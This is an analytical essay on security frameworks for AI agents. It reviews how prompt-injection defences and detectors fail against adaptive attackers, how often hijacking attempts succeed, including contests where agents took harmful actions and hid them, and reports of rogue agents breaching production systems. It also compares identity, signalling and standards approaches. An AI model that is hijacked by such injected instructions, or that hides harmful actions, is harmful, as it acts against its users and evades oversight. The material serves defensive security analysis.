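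The list of threats also has problems. Nguyen and colleagues wrote a long technical description of multi-agent systems and had a generative AI model reason about what could go wrong with each part, which produced about 1,700 candidates. The abstract mentions validation by "domain experts", but the method section describes an initial review by one professional with an NVIDIA certification. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that the threats are plausible routes of attack and not necessarily confirmed vulnerabilities. All threats also count equally, and only seven of the 193 concern injection, so a framework that ignored injection would lose at most 3.6 percentage points. Another 34 concern non-determinism, the tendency of a model to behave differently from one run to the next. Because the study looks for threats that arise from agents working together, it is a poor guide to a support agent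 working alone.

The abstract's claim that no framework achieves majority coverage of any single category of threat can't be right as stated, because OWASP could not cover 65.3% of the whole list if it covered half or less of every category. A figure caption suggests the intended claim was that in no category do most frameworks provide meaningful coverage. That claim is inferred from average scores below 1.6, but the inference is shaky too, since the average for memory poisoning, 1.578, could arise if 58% of the scores were 2 and the rest were 1. The ranking of frameworks doesn't depend on either claim, but the study is better evidence that the documents differ widely than of exactly how much each one covers.

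### Tests against attackers who adapt

Coverage scores come from reading documents, but measuring a control's strength requires attacking it. The result depends heavily on how hard the attacker tries.

An early demonstration came in January 2025 from *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a part of NIST. CAISI staff used AgentDojo, an open-source test from ETH Zurich that simulates office work, travel booking, workplace chat and banking. Their agents ran on a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that was then among the best at resisting hijacking. The strongest ready-made attack succeeded 11% of the time. Staff then developed new attacks on some of the office tasks with red teamers, people who attack a system to find its weaknesses, from the UK AI Security Institute. On office tasks they had held back, the success rate rose to 81%. The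 new attacks also worked in the other three settings, so an attacker may not need to know much about a particular company's software.

CAISI also found that repeating attacks raised their average success rate across five harmful tasks from 57% with one attempt to 80% with 25 attempts at each. Success rates varied widely between tasks. Some of the most damaging tasks, such as sending out a large amount of the user's data, succeeded less often, but a lower success rate offers little protection if the attacker can keep trying.

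That model is long out of date, but the same thing happened to newer defences. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 published defences. Some were meant to stop prompt injection and others jailbreaks, in which users themselves try to get around a model's safeguards. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but Nasr and colleagues got above 90% against most of the 12 defences.

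The tests covered four kinds of defence. Two defences that rely on careful wording of the agent's instructions let through as little as 1% of the fixed attacks but more than 95% of the adaptive ones. A model trained to resist known injections let through 2% of the fixed attacks and 96% of the adaptive ones. Defences that depend on a test meant to be secret from the attacker also failed. The fourth kind matters most for the Blueprint's security gateway, because it consists of separate detectors that inspect text for malicious content. The adaptive attacks beat three of the four detectors, including a commercial product from Google, more than 90% of the time, and the fourth 71% of the time. Combining several detectors did not solve the problem.

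The conditions favoured the attackers, who had large computing budgets and, in the detector tests, could see how suspicious the detector was after each attempt. A stranger who sends support tickets sees much less. But the group also ran a competition with more than 500 human participants, who often had only limited feedback. On a selected set of scenarios, the automated attack succeeded in 69%, while the participants collectively succeeded in all of them. Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors worth having because they are easy to install and stop unsophisticated attacks. The gateway is therefore worth installing, but a company has no good reason to rely on it.

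Other tests support the same conclusion with smaller numbers. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) cites a study by Zhan and colleagues, whose attacks succeeded more than half the time against each of the eight defences they tested. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compares fixed and adaptive attacks on the same defences for a small open model. The strongest attack on each defence succeeded 21.7% of the time on average when fixed and 41.8% when adaptive. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) uses a three-stage test. One filter blocked nearly all attacks in the first two stages but let through an appreciable number in the third, when the attacker could adapt to it.

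Leading models have become much harder to hijack. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made more than 271,000 attempts on 13 models. An attempt succeeded only if the agent took the harmful action and met rules about hiding it. Contestants succeeded 8,648 times, at rates from 0.5% for the most resistant model to 8.5% for the least. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* adds that contestants hijacked every model at least once. Attacks that worked on resistant models were likely to work on weaker ones, but the reverse was seldom true.

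A 0.5% attack success rate can still be unsafe if the attacker can send tickets for free. If each attempt had an independent 0.5% chance, 200 tickets would give the attacker a 63% chance of at least one success. Real attempts are less independent. In CAISI's earlier test, the success rate was 57% for a single try and only 80% after 25 tries. Independent tries would have succeeded almost every time, so some tasks must have repeatedly withstood attack. Sending hundreds of tickets also gives the company's monitoring hundreds of chances to detect the attack.

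The latest of these tests is from Google DeepMind. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) report that fixed attacks had stopped working on leading models by mid-2025, and that fewer than 1% of the attacks carried over from the competition now succeed against recent Gemini models and some Claude models. They therefore built 100 new scenarios and used a group of cooperating AI agents to attack them. The attacker's goal was an unrelated and often harmless action, so a model could not pass just by recognising something dangerous. The most resistant model, Gemini 4 Argon, held out in 87% of scenarios through 150 attempts and in 66% through the full 320. Three open-weight models, Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, held out in 1%.

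The attacker's ability strongly affected the results. In the 87% result, Gemini 4 Argon faced a copy of itself. When weaker models attacked, also without seeing its reasoning, it resisted all 150 attempts in more than 96% of scenarios. A test result therefore becomes less reliable as attackers get better models, even if the defence stays the same. Kurakin and colleagues switched off Google's safety classifiers and the other defences that surround its models, so these figures describe the models alone. In a smaller test on AgentDojo they left such defences on, and a version of their attack on the older Gemini 3.6 Flash succeeded in 6 of 80 scenarios within 25 attempts. The two tests differ too much to show how far the surrounding defences helped, but those defences did not stop every attack.

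### Controls outside the model

Controls that don't depend on a model recognising the attack have done better, which fits David C's advice to surround the model with limits. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine arrangements of defences against an AI attacker that revised its attempts over hundreds of rounds. Every arrangement that relied on the model to protect itself eventually broke. Ordinary code that checked each response before the user saw it allowed no leaks in 15,000 attacks. However, the models were guarding planted secrets, which code can search for because they are known in advance. A support agent has to include some customer details in its replies, so its filter must determine whose details they are and who is asking.

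A stricter approach is CaMeL, which works out from the user's request what the agent should do and then enforces rules on where data may go. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) tested it alongside six other arrangements against attacks that corrupt the data an agent works with instead of giving it new instructions. The strict version of CaMeL, which also tracks indirect influence, as when a stranger's text affects which of two steps the agent takes next, stopped every attack. All the others, including the normal version, let through between 22.2% and 50% of attacks.

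Nasr and colleagues broke other defenses that had scored zero, so this score deserves some suspicion. It has a sounder basis, though, because the software blocks forbidden data flows whatever the attacker writes, as long as the rules are right. The paper warns that complete rules are much harder to write for real work than for a benchmark. At the support desk, somebody would have to decide in advance which facts from a ticket may determine which customer's record the agent opens, and rules that are too strict would stop the agent from doing its job.

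*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) accepts that such controls take engineering time and make systems slower and less useful. They can also fail. In one example from the paper, test runs that were supposed to be isolated could communicate through shared storage. The paper's main argument for these controls is that an engineer can check a rule and the software that enforces it against a written specification, but can assess a model's judgement only by repeatedly attacking it.

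In the agent incidents that came to light between July and October 2026, credentials had been left where agents could find them, test environments had been connected to the internet by mistake, and none of the affected Indian organisations had detected the intrusions on their own, according to SC Media's *AI agents breach production systems, spread malware in major exploits*, Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue* and The Indian Express' *IT, finance firms among targets of rogue Anthropic, OpenAI agents*.

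### What the frameworks offer as proof

Current frameworks, including Agent Baseline, OWASP's top ten for agents and NIST's principles for agent identity, rest mostly on expert agreement. That agreement has some value, especially where the advice restates what decades of security practice have shown about passwords and access rights. It is worth less for prompt injection, where the experts who proposed the 12 defences that Nasr and colleagues attacked mostly believed their defences worked.

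The Blueprint Alliance has interoperability tests, and the Model Context Protocol has a conformance suite. These can show that the ticket system understands a message to suspend the support agent, but not that the message arrives before the customer table is gone. ServiceNow certifies its partners' products, some of which it also sells. Neither the Blueprint nor Agent Baseline reports an attack test on a system built to its design, so outsiders can't tell which would hold up better against a determined attacker.

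Agent Baseline's control CON-01 requires companies to produce their own evidence before they deploy a release. A company could meet this requirement by testing against a fixed set of known attacks, and get results as reassuring as those once published for defences that were later broken. The control would be stronger if it specified an attacker who knows the defence, a minimum number of attempts, and a date after which the company must test again. Nasr and colleagues point out that even a good evaluation can never prove that a defence is robust, only that serious attempts to break it failed.

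Checking that a control exists is also much easier than checking that it works. A company can truthfully tell an auditor that it scans an agent's tools before connecting them, even if the scanner works poorly. *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026) tested Cisco's scanner on tampered tools. The scanner caught them at a rate close to chance and raised many false alarms. It also could not see attacks that arrive by other routes, which made up 51% of the paper's collection of attacks. The paper's own detectors, which monitor what a program does on the operating system, did better on the same tools, though the researchers had an interest in that result.

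*A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution* (Tripathi, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) traces part of the problem to how frameworks are written. OWASP's verification standard lists requirements that a tester can check, NIST's risk framework organises how a company manages risk, and MITRE ATLAS describes what attackers do. None of them specifies whether a particular agent may make a particular call for a particular user at a given moment. The researchers, who work at Volkswagen and Scania companies, turned such guidance into rules that software applies at every step. For example, when one agent calls another, the second can never have looser limits than the first. In their evaluation, the software intervened in 94.8% of the events that broke a rule, and agents still completed 86.9% of their tasks. Because they tested it against their own rules, the result shows that software can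 enforce such guidance without stopping agents from doing most of their work, but not whether the rules would stop an attacker.

NIST regards the measurement of AI security as unfinished. It wrote that responses to its January Federal Register notice may help CAISI develop methods for assessing the security of AI systems.

### Whether following a framework reduces incidents

Even a strong control protects only the organisations that install it, and IBM's annual report on data breaches suggests that many don't. In 2025, 97% of the organisations with an AI-related breach lacked proper access controls, according to TechTarget's *Rise of AI exploits and the cost of shadow AI*. The 2026 figure was 92%, according to AI Central's *The Tireless Threat*, which also reports that the share of breached organisations with no AI policy rose from 63% to 68%. The share of organisations that require IT approval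 before anyone deploys an AI tool fell from 45% to 38%.

The 92% alone does not prove that access controls prevent breaches, because the share of organisations without a breach that lack them could be just as high. The numbers also cover AI systems of every kind, so they are only a rough guide to agents. Still, they suggest that many organisations lack basic measures and would gain little from a more refined framework.

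Nobody has published a comparison of incident rates between companies that follow an agent framework and companies that don't. The closest evidence from older security standards comes from Cyber Essentials, a British government scheme launched in 2014 that requires five basic measures: firewalls, secure settings, prompt software updates, control over user accounts, and protection against malware. The UK government reports that organisations with these controls make 92% fewer cyber insurance claims.

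The 92% difference is large, but organisations choose whether to take part, so the share that the controls themselves account for is unknown. An organisation that applies for the certificate probably already employs somebody who cares about updates, and it might have made fewer claims anyway. The controls very likely contributed something, since many ordinary attackers get in through unpatched software and weak passwords.

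The result probably carries over to some agent controls better than to others. Cyber Essentials targets common attacks by people who will move on if the first attempt fails, and its measures are few and concrete. Narrow credentials and blocked destinations are similar in both respects. A detector for malicious instructions is not, because the attacker can keep rewording the ticket until something gets through. Adoption can also be slow. More than ten years after Cyber Essentials began, only a small minority of British businesses hold a certificate.

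Official advice can also be too vague to follow. *Security Best Practices* (David Barrera, Christopher Bellman and Paul van Oorschot, 2023) examined 1,013 pieces of industry, government and academic advice on securing internet-connected devices such as cameras and thermostats. By the paper's definition, 68% were not actionable practices, meaning ones a reader could carry out. Much of the advice named a desired outcome, such as a secure device, without giving the steps to achieve it.

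The agent frameworks contain both specific actions and broader outcomes. An engineer can set up Agent Baseline's rule to deny all outgoing traffic except to listed destinations this week. Its requirement to remove or constrain dangerous combinations of capabilities is closer to an outcome, because the support agent needs to read tickets, look up customers and send replies, and the company still has to decide what to give up. The woman at the Black Hat panel who didn't know what to do on Monday made much the same complaint as Barrera and his colleagues. Specific advice can still be bad, though. "Install a prompt-injection detector" is actionable, but an adaptive attacker would get past most of the detectors that Nasr and colleagues tested.

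Barrera, Bellman and van Oorschot also found that 73% of the actionable advice concerned developing the device's software, which only its manufacturer can change. Many companies will likewise buy their support agent from a supplier. They can restrict the agent's accounts and network connections, but for the checks inside the agent they depend on what the supplier built and will let them test.

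## Which parts of agent security have to be common

A support agent like the one in Docker's example may run on one company's platform, read tickets in a second company's software and query a database from a third. Okta's *Securing the agentic enterprise* (2026) argues that agents constantly cross between suppliers in this way, and that a control that works with only one supplier stops working when the agent moves to another. Identities, delegated rights and warnings must therefore take a form that every supplier's software can read. The case for a single architecture relies heavily on this argument for interoperability, the ability of products from different makers to work together.

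Some agents, such as one that drafts replies inside a single ticketing product, may never cross that product's boundary, so their suppliers can protect them with any private format.

Some controls work without the other side's cooperation, so the claim that controls fail at the boundary is also too broad. The company's rule against traffic to unapproved addresses works even if the database supplier doesn't know about it, as does a sandbox or a requirement that a person approve refunds. Controls fail at the boundary when they depend on information from the other side. The database can't turn away a suspended agent unless it receives notice of the suspension, and it can't limit a query to one customer's record unless the request identifies the customer the agent is helping. So a part of agent security has to be common if it only works when somebody else's software understands a message.

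Suppliers could write translators between their products instead of agreeing on a format. But if a company's support desk uses six products, connecting every pair takes 15 translators, all of which need maintenance. With a common format, each product needs only one adapter. Each new product that uses the format also makes it more useful to the others, which economists call a network effect. But the company would save just as much work if all six products connected to a single vendor's gateway. The argument therefore justifies a common format, but doesn't establish whether it should be open or who should control it.

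Okta's worked example of delegation shows what such a format must include. An employee asks a chat assistant a question, an orchestrating agent passes it to a second agent on Amazon's platform, and that agent queries a database. In the unprotected version, the database log shows only a generic service account. In Okta's version, each agent exchanges its token for one with narrower permissions before the next call. The final token allows the second agent only to read that database. It identifies the employee as the person the request is made for, and a nested field lists the agents and the chat application the request passed through.

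That field comes from RFC 8693, the IETF's 2020 standard for exchanging OAuth tokens. Under it, the recipient is to base its decision on the current agent and treat the earlier ones as information only. A database can therefore log the whole chain, but a supplier that wanted to refuse requests because of an earlier agent would need an additional agreement. Okta sells the product in the example, and the company in it is a composite, but Okta's argument for common standards is still sound because a database can't use the chain if it can't read the field.

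### Passing a warning from one vendor to another

Suppose a runtime monitor from one vendor notices that the support agent, which normally reads one customer record per ticket, has asked for the whole table. The company's identity system comes from a second vendor and its database from a third. The Shared Signals Framework and its profile CAEP let these systems pass the warning to one another.

The company has to connect the products before anything goes wrong. The framework calls the monitor a transmitter and the identity system a receiver. The identity system obtains an OAuth token and uses it to request a stream of events from the monitor. It can receive events as they happen or collect them at intervals, which adds delay. It also fetches the monitor's public key to check that messages are genuine, and can request a test message.

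When the monitor detects the query, it sends a short signed record that identifies the agent and contains one event. *OpenID Continuous Access Evaluation Profile 1.0* (CAEP; Cappalli and Tulshibagwale, 2025) defines eight types of event, and the one that fits here is a change in risk level. It gives the new level as low, medium or high, and the monitor can add a reason. The identity system checks the signature, finds the agent in its directory and applies its own policy. CAEP lets a receiver reduce access in response to a warning but doesn't require it to. Here the policy is to suspend the agent and revoke its tokens.

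The database may keep accepting the agent's token after the session is revoked, because many services check a token's signature and expiry time themselves without contacting the system that issued it. One of Okta's sample tokens lasts an hour, which is long enough to copy a customer table. The identity system therefore also acts as a transmitter, notifying the database and the ticket system that the agent's session has been revoked. This message needs to contain little more than the identity of the session, and both systems can act on it without any information about the monitor.

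Before the Shared Signals and CAEP specifications, systems that relied on another organisation's login had no way to receive security updates after the user logged in, although sessions often lasted days or weeks (OpenID Foundation, 2025). The foundation names Apple, IBM and Okta among the adopters. Reaching agreement took more than six years of work by tens of companies, according to Tulshibagwale (2025) in *SGNL welcomes the publication of the final Shared Signals and CAEP specifications!*

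CAEP predates most of the agent frameworks. Its risk warnings must state what kind of thing is at risk, such as a user, a device or a session, but there is no category for an agent. The profile does mention "robotic users", so a monitor could describe the support agent as a user. This works if the agent has its own identity. If it runs under an employee's login, the warning identifies the employee, and the identity system may lock her out while the staff look for the agent.

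A bigger problem is that CAEP lets products choose which events they support. The OpenID Foundation is preparing a narrower profile to make sure they can work together. *CAEP Interoperability Profile 1.0* (Tulshibagwale, Deshpande and Schreiber, 2026) specifies the signature algorithm, the minimum key size and how the receiver obtains permission. But a product conforms if it supports one of three uses: revoked sessions, changed credentials, or devices that no longer comply with company policy. A monitor that reports only on devices and an identity system that handles only revoked sessions could both conform and have no event in common. The change in risk level, which carried the original warning, isn't among the three. The editors work for CrowdStrike and Okta, two founders of the Blueprint Alliance, so the alliance is well placed to ask for stricter requirements.

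The profile isn't final either. OpenID Foundation's *Public Review Period for Proposed OpenID CAEP Interoperability Profile Final Specification* (2026) records that the working group decided on 15 September to revise the draft after public comments and then restart the reviews. The group had set no new dates by late November.

Products also lag behind the specifications. Okta said in June that the first phase of its kill switch, built on the Shared Signals Framework, was in place. In late September the switch could deactivate a flagged agent, which blocks new sessions, but Okta still planned to add revocation of active tokens and sessions at its gateway (Anthony, 2026, *Okta builds shared architecture for agent runtime security*). An attacker would be using those active sessions during the theft.

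### Amazon, Meta and an agent without a common identity

When an agent enters another company's system without a shared protocol, the two companies can end up in a dispute, as Meta and Amazon did in September 2026. On 8 September, Meta introduced Muse, a personal agent that shops, books and handles email for its users. Muse browsed Amazon's store through the same pages as human customers. Amazon asked Meta to remove the store from Muse, Meta declined, and Amazon began blocking the agent on 20 September, according to The Business Times' *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI agent from its retail site* (2026).

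Amazon's security objections were that Muse didn't identify itself while browsing and that it appeared to capture and store customers' credentials. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports Meta's position that Muse can't see passwords, because whatever a user shares goes into secure storage that the agent can use without seeing the contents. Neither company could settle this by inspecting a message, since Amazon saw only what looked like a customer logging in.

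The existing tools didn't help much. Websites use a file called robots.txt to tell automated visitors where they may go, but it addresses them by name, and Manic (2026) explains in *Amazon Blocked Meta's Muse, And Robots.txt Had Nothing To Say* that Muse had no name to list. Amazon fell back on its Conditions of Use. Its terms for agents, in a copy kept by ConductAtlas, require them to include the word "Agent" and their name in a line of text that browsers send with every request. Anyone can type that line, and an opinion piece in Infosecurity Magazine compares the requirement to asking visitors to state their name at an unmonitored door. The piece also objects that if every platform writes its own rule, every developer has to build a separate handshake for each platform.

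A cryptographic signature is harder to fake. Cloudflare, whose services sit in front of much of the web, accepts signatures as one way to verify a bot, according to Business Standard's *Why AI agents need an identity layer to act safely*. Rijo (2026) reports in *Meta's Muse agent gains a signed ID in a quiet test* that Meta began signing some of Muse's requests around 12 October without announcing it, though few carried a signature by the end of the month.

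Also in October, Meta and the software company Sierra published a draft protocol, the Personal Agent Protocol, or "Poppy". A participating company posts connection instructions for agents in a file on its website and decides which agents to admit. The customer signs in on the company's own page and chooses whether the agent may only look at the account or also make changes. Without something like this, a company can either block agents or let them sign in as the customer. Help Net Security's *Descope Envoy brings AI agent authentication to consumer apps* (2026) points out that in the second case nothing in the session shows that an agent was involved, so if an order goes wrong, the logs attribute the mistake to the customer. It also reports that in October JPMorgan Chase blocked outside agents from directly accessing customer accounts.

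Poppy could have answered both of Amazon's security objections, but that probably wouldn't have ended the dispute. The blockade was still in place on 25 November, when *Meta and Amazon discuss ending Muse shopping bot blockade* (Herrera, 2026) reported that the talks focused on search results and advertising. Amazon earns $68.6 billion a year from advertisements, which an agent might never show its user. Amazon's terms also forbid access by any agent it has asked to stay away, even if the agent identifies itself.

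An agent's maker may not want it identified, either. Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity in 2025 for allegedly concealing its shopping agents. If sites use identification mainly to block agents, makers that label theirs honestly are at a disadvantage. The case is therefore good evidence that companies without a common protocol resort to crude measures, but it gives little reason to think a protocol would have made them cooperate. Amazon also hadn't invited Perplexity's agents, whereas the support desk's suppliers work for the same customer, who can insist that they connect.

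### How OAuth's options became a problem

Poppy and the CAEP profile both rely on OAuth, as does much of the software that agents use. OAuth's history shows that a common standard can still leave much of its security to the people who implement it.

OAuth 1.0 required a program to sign every request with a secret key, and developers found the signatures hard to get right. OAuth 2.0 replaced them with bearer tokens, which work for whoever holds them, and relied on the encrypted connection to protect the tokens from theft. It also offered several ways to obtain a token, to suit different kinds of software, and left many details to developers.

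Eran Hammer, the lead author and editor of OAuth 2.0, resigned in July 2012 and took his name off the document. He wrote that large companies had pushed the working group towards so much flexibility that the result was only a blueprint for a protocol. He thought developers who understood web security well could build something safe with it, but most developers would not. The IETF published OAuth 2.0 that October as a "framework", with a warning that it was likely to produce "a wide range of non-interoperable implementations".

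Some of OAuth's options turned out to be dangerous. The "implicit" procedure delivered the token through the browser's address bar, where scripts on the page and the browsing history could expose it. The password procedure had the user type a password into the program that wanted access, which OAuth was meant to avoid. Loose checks on the return address let attackers redirect the exchange to a page they controlled. *OAuth Demystified for Mobile Application Developers*, a 2014 study by Eric Chen and colleagues, found that 89 of 149 mobile apps using OAuth had implemented it incorrectly and were vulnerable. The developers were only partly to blame, because the specification was written mainly for websites.

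The IETF repaired OAuth in stages. In 2015 it published an extension, PKCE, in which the program creates a secret at the start and reveals it only when it collects the token, so an attacker who intercepts the exchange halfway gets nothing useful. Its security guidance of January 2025 prohibits the password procedure, advises against the implicit one and requires return addresses to match exactly. The OAuth 2.1 draft, in progress since 2020, omits both procedures and generally requires PKCE. Removing a bad option from the official advice thus took more than twelve years, and old systems can keep using it for longer.

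The Model Context Protocol benefited from this work. Its first version, in November 2024, had no standard way to authorize access. The March 2025 revision adopted the OAuth 2.1 draft, so the protocol never offered the older OAuth procedures that had caused trouble. The June revision required programs to state which server a token is for, which helps stop a malicious server from reusing it elsewhere. Both revisions left authorization optional.

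Flexibility may have helped OAuth 2.0 replace the stricter OAuth 1.0, although support from Google, Facebook and Microsoft probably mattered at least as much as the design. A standard can reasonably allow some choices, since a protocol protects people only if it is adopted. Options that affect only convenience do little harm, but an option that weakens security hurts people who didn't choose it, because customers can't see which procedure a supplier picked and attackers look for suppliers that picked badly.

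The newer agent protocols incorporate some of this. The CAEP profile forbids tokens in web addresses, which an early OAuth 2.0 specification allowed. Poppy, however, lets agents sign in with the customer's email and password if the company allows it. This is safer than having Muse pose as a shopper, because the company has agreed to it and the session still shows that an agent is acting. But companies will be tempted to allow it because it requires the fewest changes to their existing login, which is also why they once chose OAuth's password procedure.

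### From common messages to a common architecture

A common form for identities, delegation and warnings doesn't require everyone to adopt one architecture. The support desk could follow Agent Baseline while its database supplier follows the Blueprint, and the message about the revoked session would still get through, because it doesn't depend on how many gateways the agent's traffic passes through, whether anything scans attachments, or who approves refunds. Websites and browsers similarly share the encryption protocol TLS without any agreement on how to build the rest of their systems.

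Blueprint Alliance writes that the Blueprint's risk system "can leverage" the Shared Signals Framework and CAEP, so a company could follow the architecture without using either. A company that buys only from one vendor might lose little by doing so. If it later bought a monitor from another vendor, it would have the recommended components, but the new monitor couldn't exchange warnings with the others.

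Common messages aren't quite enough, though. The monitor and the identity system must be able to match their identifiers to the same agent, which is difficult if Okta claims its directory is the official record and ServiceNow claims its registry is. They also need to agree on what the terms in the messages mean. CAEP defines three levels of risk but not how to assign them, so one vendor's "high" might be another's "medium". An identity system that suspends agents only at "high" would then suspend an agent based on one vendor's rating but not the other's.

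They must also agree on how a system confirms that it has acted on a warning. The Blueprint expects a system to publish a confirmation once it has contained an agent. None of CAEP's eight event types is a confirmation, although a database that can send events as well as receive them could reply with its own revoked-session message. Without a reply, the security team cannot tell whether the system acted on the warning.

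Agent security therefore needs a common message format, common identifiers, shared meanings for the main terms and some minimum response. That is more than a protocol usually specifies but much less than the Blueprint contains. Agreeing on it doesn't require one organisation to write everything. *W3C, IETF, and the Emerging Shape of AI Standards* (Flanagan, 2026) found less direct duplication than one might expect in the AI work of the two bodies behind most web and internet standards.

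Control catalogues don't need this much agreement. If a customer asks for evidence under another catalogue, the company can use a mapping, a table that matches the controls in one document with those in the other. NIST's 2024 guidance on mappings, IR 8477, describes how to label two controls as equal, overlapping or unrelated, or one as containing the other.

These labels matter because a mapping that only links similar controls can mislead. Agent Baseline and the Blueprint both require companies to register their agents, but the Blueprint exempts agents on an employee's own computer, so the controls only overlap. An unlabelled table would simply match the two. A company that followed the Blueprint and relied on that table to show that it met Agent Baseline could leave the exempt agents unregistered without noticing.

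Mappings also need upkeep whenever either document changes, and the number of pairs grows with the number of catalogues, as it does for translators between products. Publishers can avoid most of this work by mapping each catalogue to one widely known document, such as NIST's Cybersecurity Framework. This requires a common vocabulary, but the catalogues can still have different requirements. A mapping error is less urgent than a failure between products, because an auditor has weeks to notice it, while the database has minutes to act on a warning.

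### What duplicate rules cost

The strongest reason to merge catalogues is to save companies the effort of proving the same thing several times. The payment-card industry faced this problem around 2000. Visa, Mastercard, American Express, Discover and JCB each had a security programme for the businesses that handled their cards, so a shop that accepted all five had to follow overlapping rules for the same customer data on the same computers. In December 2004 the companies aligned their programmes in a single standard, the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS), with twelve broad requirements. In 2006 they founded a council to maintain it.

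The card companies merged their requirements, but each kept its own enforcement programme for deciding which businesses need an outside assessment and what penalties apply. Banks pass those rules on through their contracts. Still, a shop could now prepare for one set of requirements, which almost certainly saved work.

It is much less clear whether the merger made card data safer. Nobody has compared otherwise similar businesses under the separate programmes and under the merged one, and other things changed in the same years, including American state laws that forced companies to disclose breaches. Verizon, which assesses companies against the standard, found that the share still fully compliant when checked between annual reviews rose from 11.1% in 2012 to 55.4% in 2016, then fell to 27.9% in 2019. Those companies had the same single standard throughout, so something else caused the swings,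 such as changes in the requirements or in managers' attention. The retailer Target passed its assessment in September 2013, about two months before attackers began stealing some 40 million card numbers from it.

A merged standard can improve controls indirectly. Staff who no longer fill in five questionnaires have time to fix things, and when the council strengthens a requirement, the change reaches every business that takes cards. The evidence supports the saving in audit work, but the improvement in security is a reasonable guess. Enforcement probably mattered more than the merger. A shop that ignores PCI DSS risks fines or losing its ability to take cards, whereas nothing happens to a company that ignores Agent Baseline or the Blueprint, so the duplication between those two is a small burden at present. The burden will grow if customers, insurers or regulators start to ask for one or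 the other.

A shared catalogue doesn't necessarily prevent duplication. In a 2020 report, the US Government Accountability Office examined the security rules that four federal agencies impose on the states that use their data: the FBI, the tax authority, the Social Security Administration and the agency that runs Medicare and Medicaid. All four had drawn on the same NIST catalogue of controls, yet between 49% and 79% of each agency's requirements had specific values that conflicted with those of the others.

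The conflicts arose because NIST's catalogue leaves some values for each agency to set, such as the number of failed logins after which a system must lock an account. A state can often satisfy every agency by using the strictest value, so many of these conflicts took up time more than they weakened protection. But the agencies also carried out their own assessments, and state officials reported extra staff hours and expense. A small security team that has to answer a fourth set of questions about passwords has less time to update software. The Accountability Office recommended that the agencies coordinate their requirements and assessments.

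Agent frameworks leave many such blanks for companies to fill in, including Agent Baseline's risk threshold for registration, the Blueprint's spending limit for approvals and, in both, how long a credential may last. Suppose a supplier sells the same support agent to a hospital, a bank and a state agency. If all three follow the Blueprint but fill in the blanks differently, the supplier must build three configurations and pass three assessments. If they follow different catalogues but agree on the values and accept the same attack tests as evidence, the supplier needs one configuration and one set of tests.

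## Whether a single standard is tested harder

People who favour a single standard also expect it to be more secure, because more experts will try to break it. Few people can find a flaw in a security protocol, and their time is limited. If the industry has four protocols for cutting off a hijacked agent instead of one, these experts have to divide their time, and one of the four may never get a careful review.

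Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that 100 people review a standard with one serious flaw, and each has an independent 2% chance of finding it. The chance that at least one of them finds it is 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87%. If the same reviewers were split evenly among four standards, each with its own serious flaw, the chance of finding the flaw in any given standard would be 1 − 0.98^25, or about 40%.

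Reviewers find more flaws in total when there are four standards, 1.6 on average instead of 0.87. But for a company that uses one of the four, there is a 60% chance that nobody has found the flaw in its standard, compared with 13% if everyone shares one. (If reviewers miss the flaw in a shared standard, every user has it.) Each additional reviewer also helps less. The first 25 raise the chance of finding a standard's flaw from zero to 40%, while the last 25 raise it only from 78% to 87%.

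The example assumes a fixed total number of reviewers, but four rival groups might each pay their own reviewers. If each group had 100, each of the four standards would be tested as well as a single one. The example also assumes that all the reviewers can read the text and want to. If only ten of the 100 can get a copy of the single standard, the chance of finding its flaw is 18%, lower than for each of the four standards in the example.

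The 2% may also fall, because a standard that has to satisfy every member of a large consortium can become so complicated that each reviewer is less likely to notice a flaw. If the chance fell to 0.5%, 100 reviewers would do no better on the merged standard than 25 did on each of the simpler ones. Reviewers with the same training also tend to look in the same places, so the hundredth may add almost nothing.

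Web encryption and Wi-Fi are test cases for the argument because almost everybody came to depend on one standard in each. Both standards are protocols, so they are better evidence about the Model Context Protocol or CAEP than about a control catalogue such as Agent Baseline.

### Ten quiet years for TLS

Netscape, which made the most popular web browser of the mid-1990s, designed SSL (Secure Sockets Layer) to encrypt traffic between browsers and websites. In *TLS*, a lecture for a winter school at Bar-Ilan University, Paterson calls version 1 "broken at birth" and version 2 flawed in several ways. Microsoft responded in 1995 with a rival, Private Communications Technology (PCT), which fixed some of version 2's flaws. Netscape then redesigned SSL as version 3. The IETF made fairly small changes to version 3 and published it in 1999 as a common standard, Transport Layer Security (TLS).

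The rivalry with PCT may have led Netscape to fix SSL 2 sooner, although Netscape had its own reasons to fix a protocol with known holes. Microsoft left PCT in Windows after SSL won, and in 2004 attackers used a bug in the PCT code to break into web servers that didn't need it.

From 1999, reviewers had one obvious target, and anyone could download its text, but the attention came about ten years later. In *An Analysis of the Transport Layer Security Protocol*, Van der Merwe (2018) describes a small number of research papers that grew sharply only in the five years or so before she wrote. She traces the change to a flaw in how TLS renegotiated connections, found in 2009, and to the BEAST and CRIME attacks of 2011 and 2012, which could steal the cookies that keep people logged in to websites. Hackers outside the universities developed both attacks.

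Researchers had warned about many of the weaknesses long before anyone exploited them.

| Weakness in TLS | Early warning or attack | Later attack |
|---|---|---|
| Predictable starting values for encryption | 1995 | BEAST, 2011 |
| Confusion between different ways of agreeing keys | 1996 | Logjam, 2015 |
| Compressing data before encrypting it | 2002 | CRIME, 2012 |
| Revealing whether a message's padding is correct | 2002 | Lucky 13, 2013 |
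| Signatures that rely on MD5, a weak hash function | 2005 | SLOTH, 2016 |

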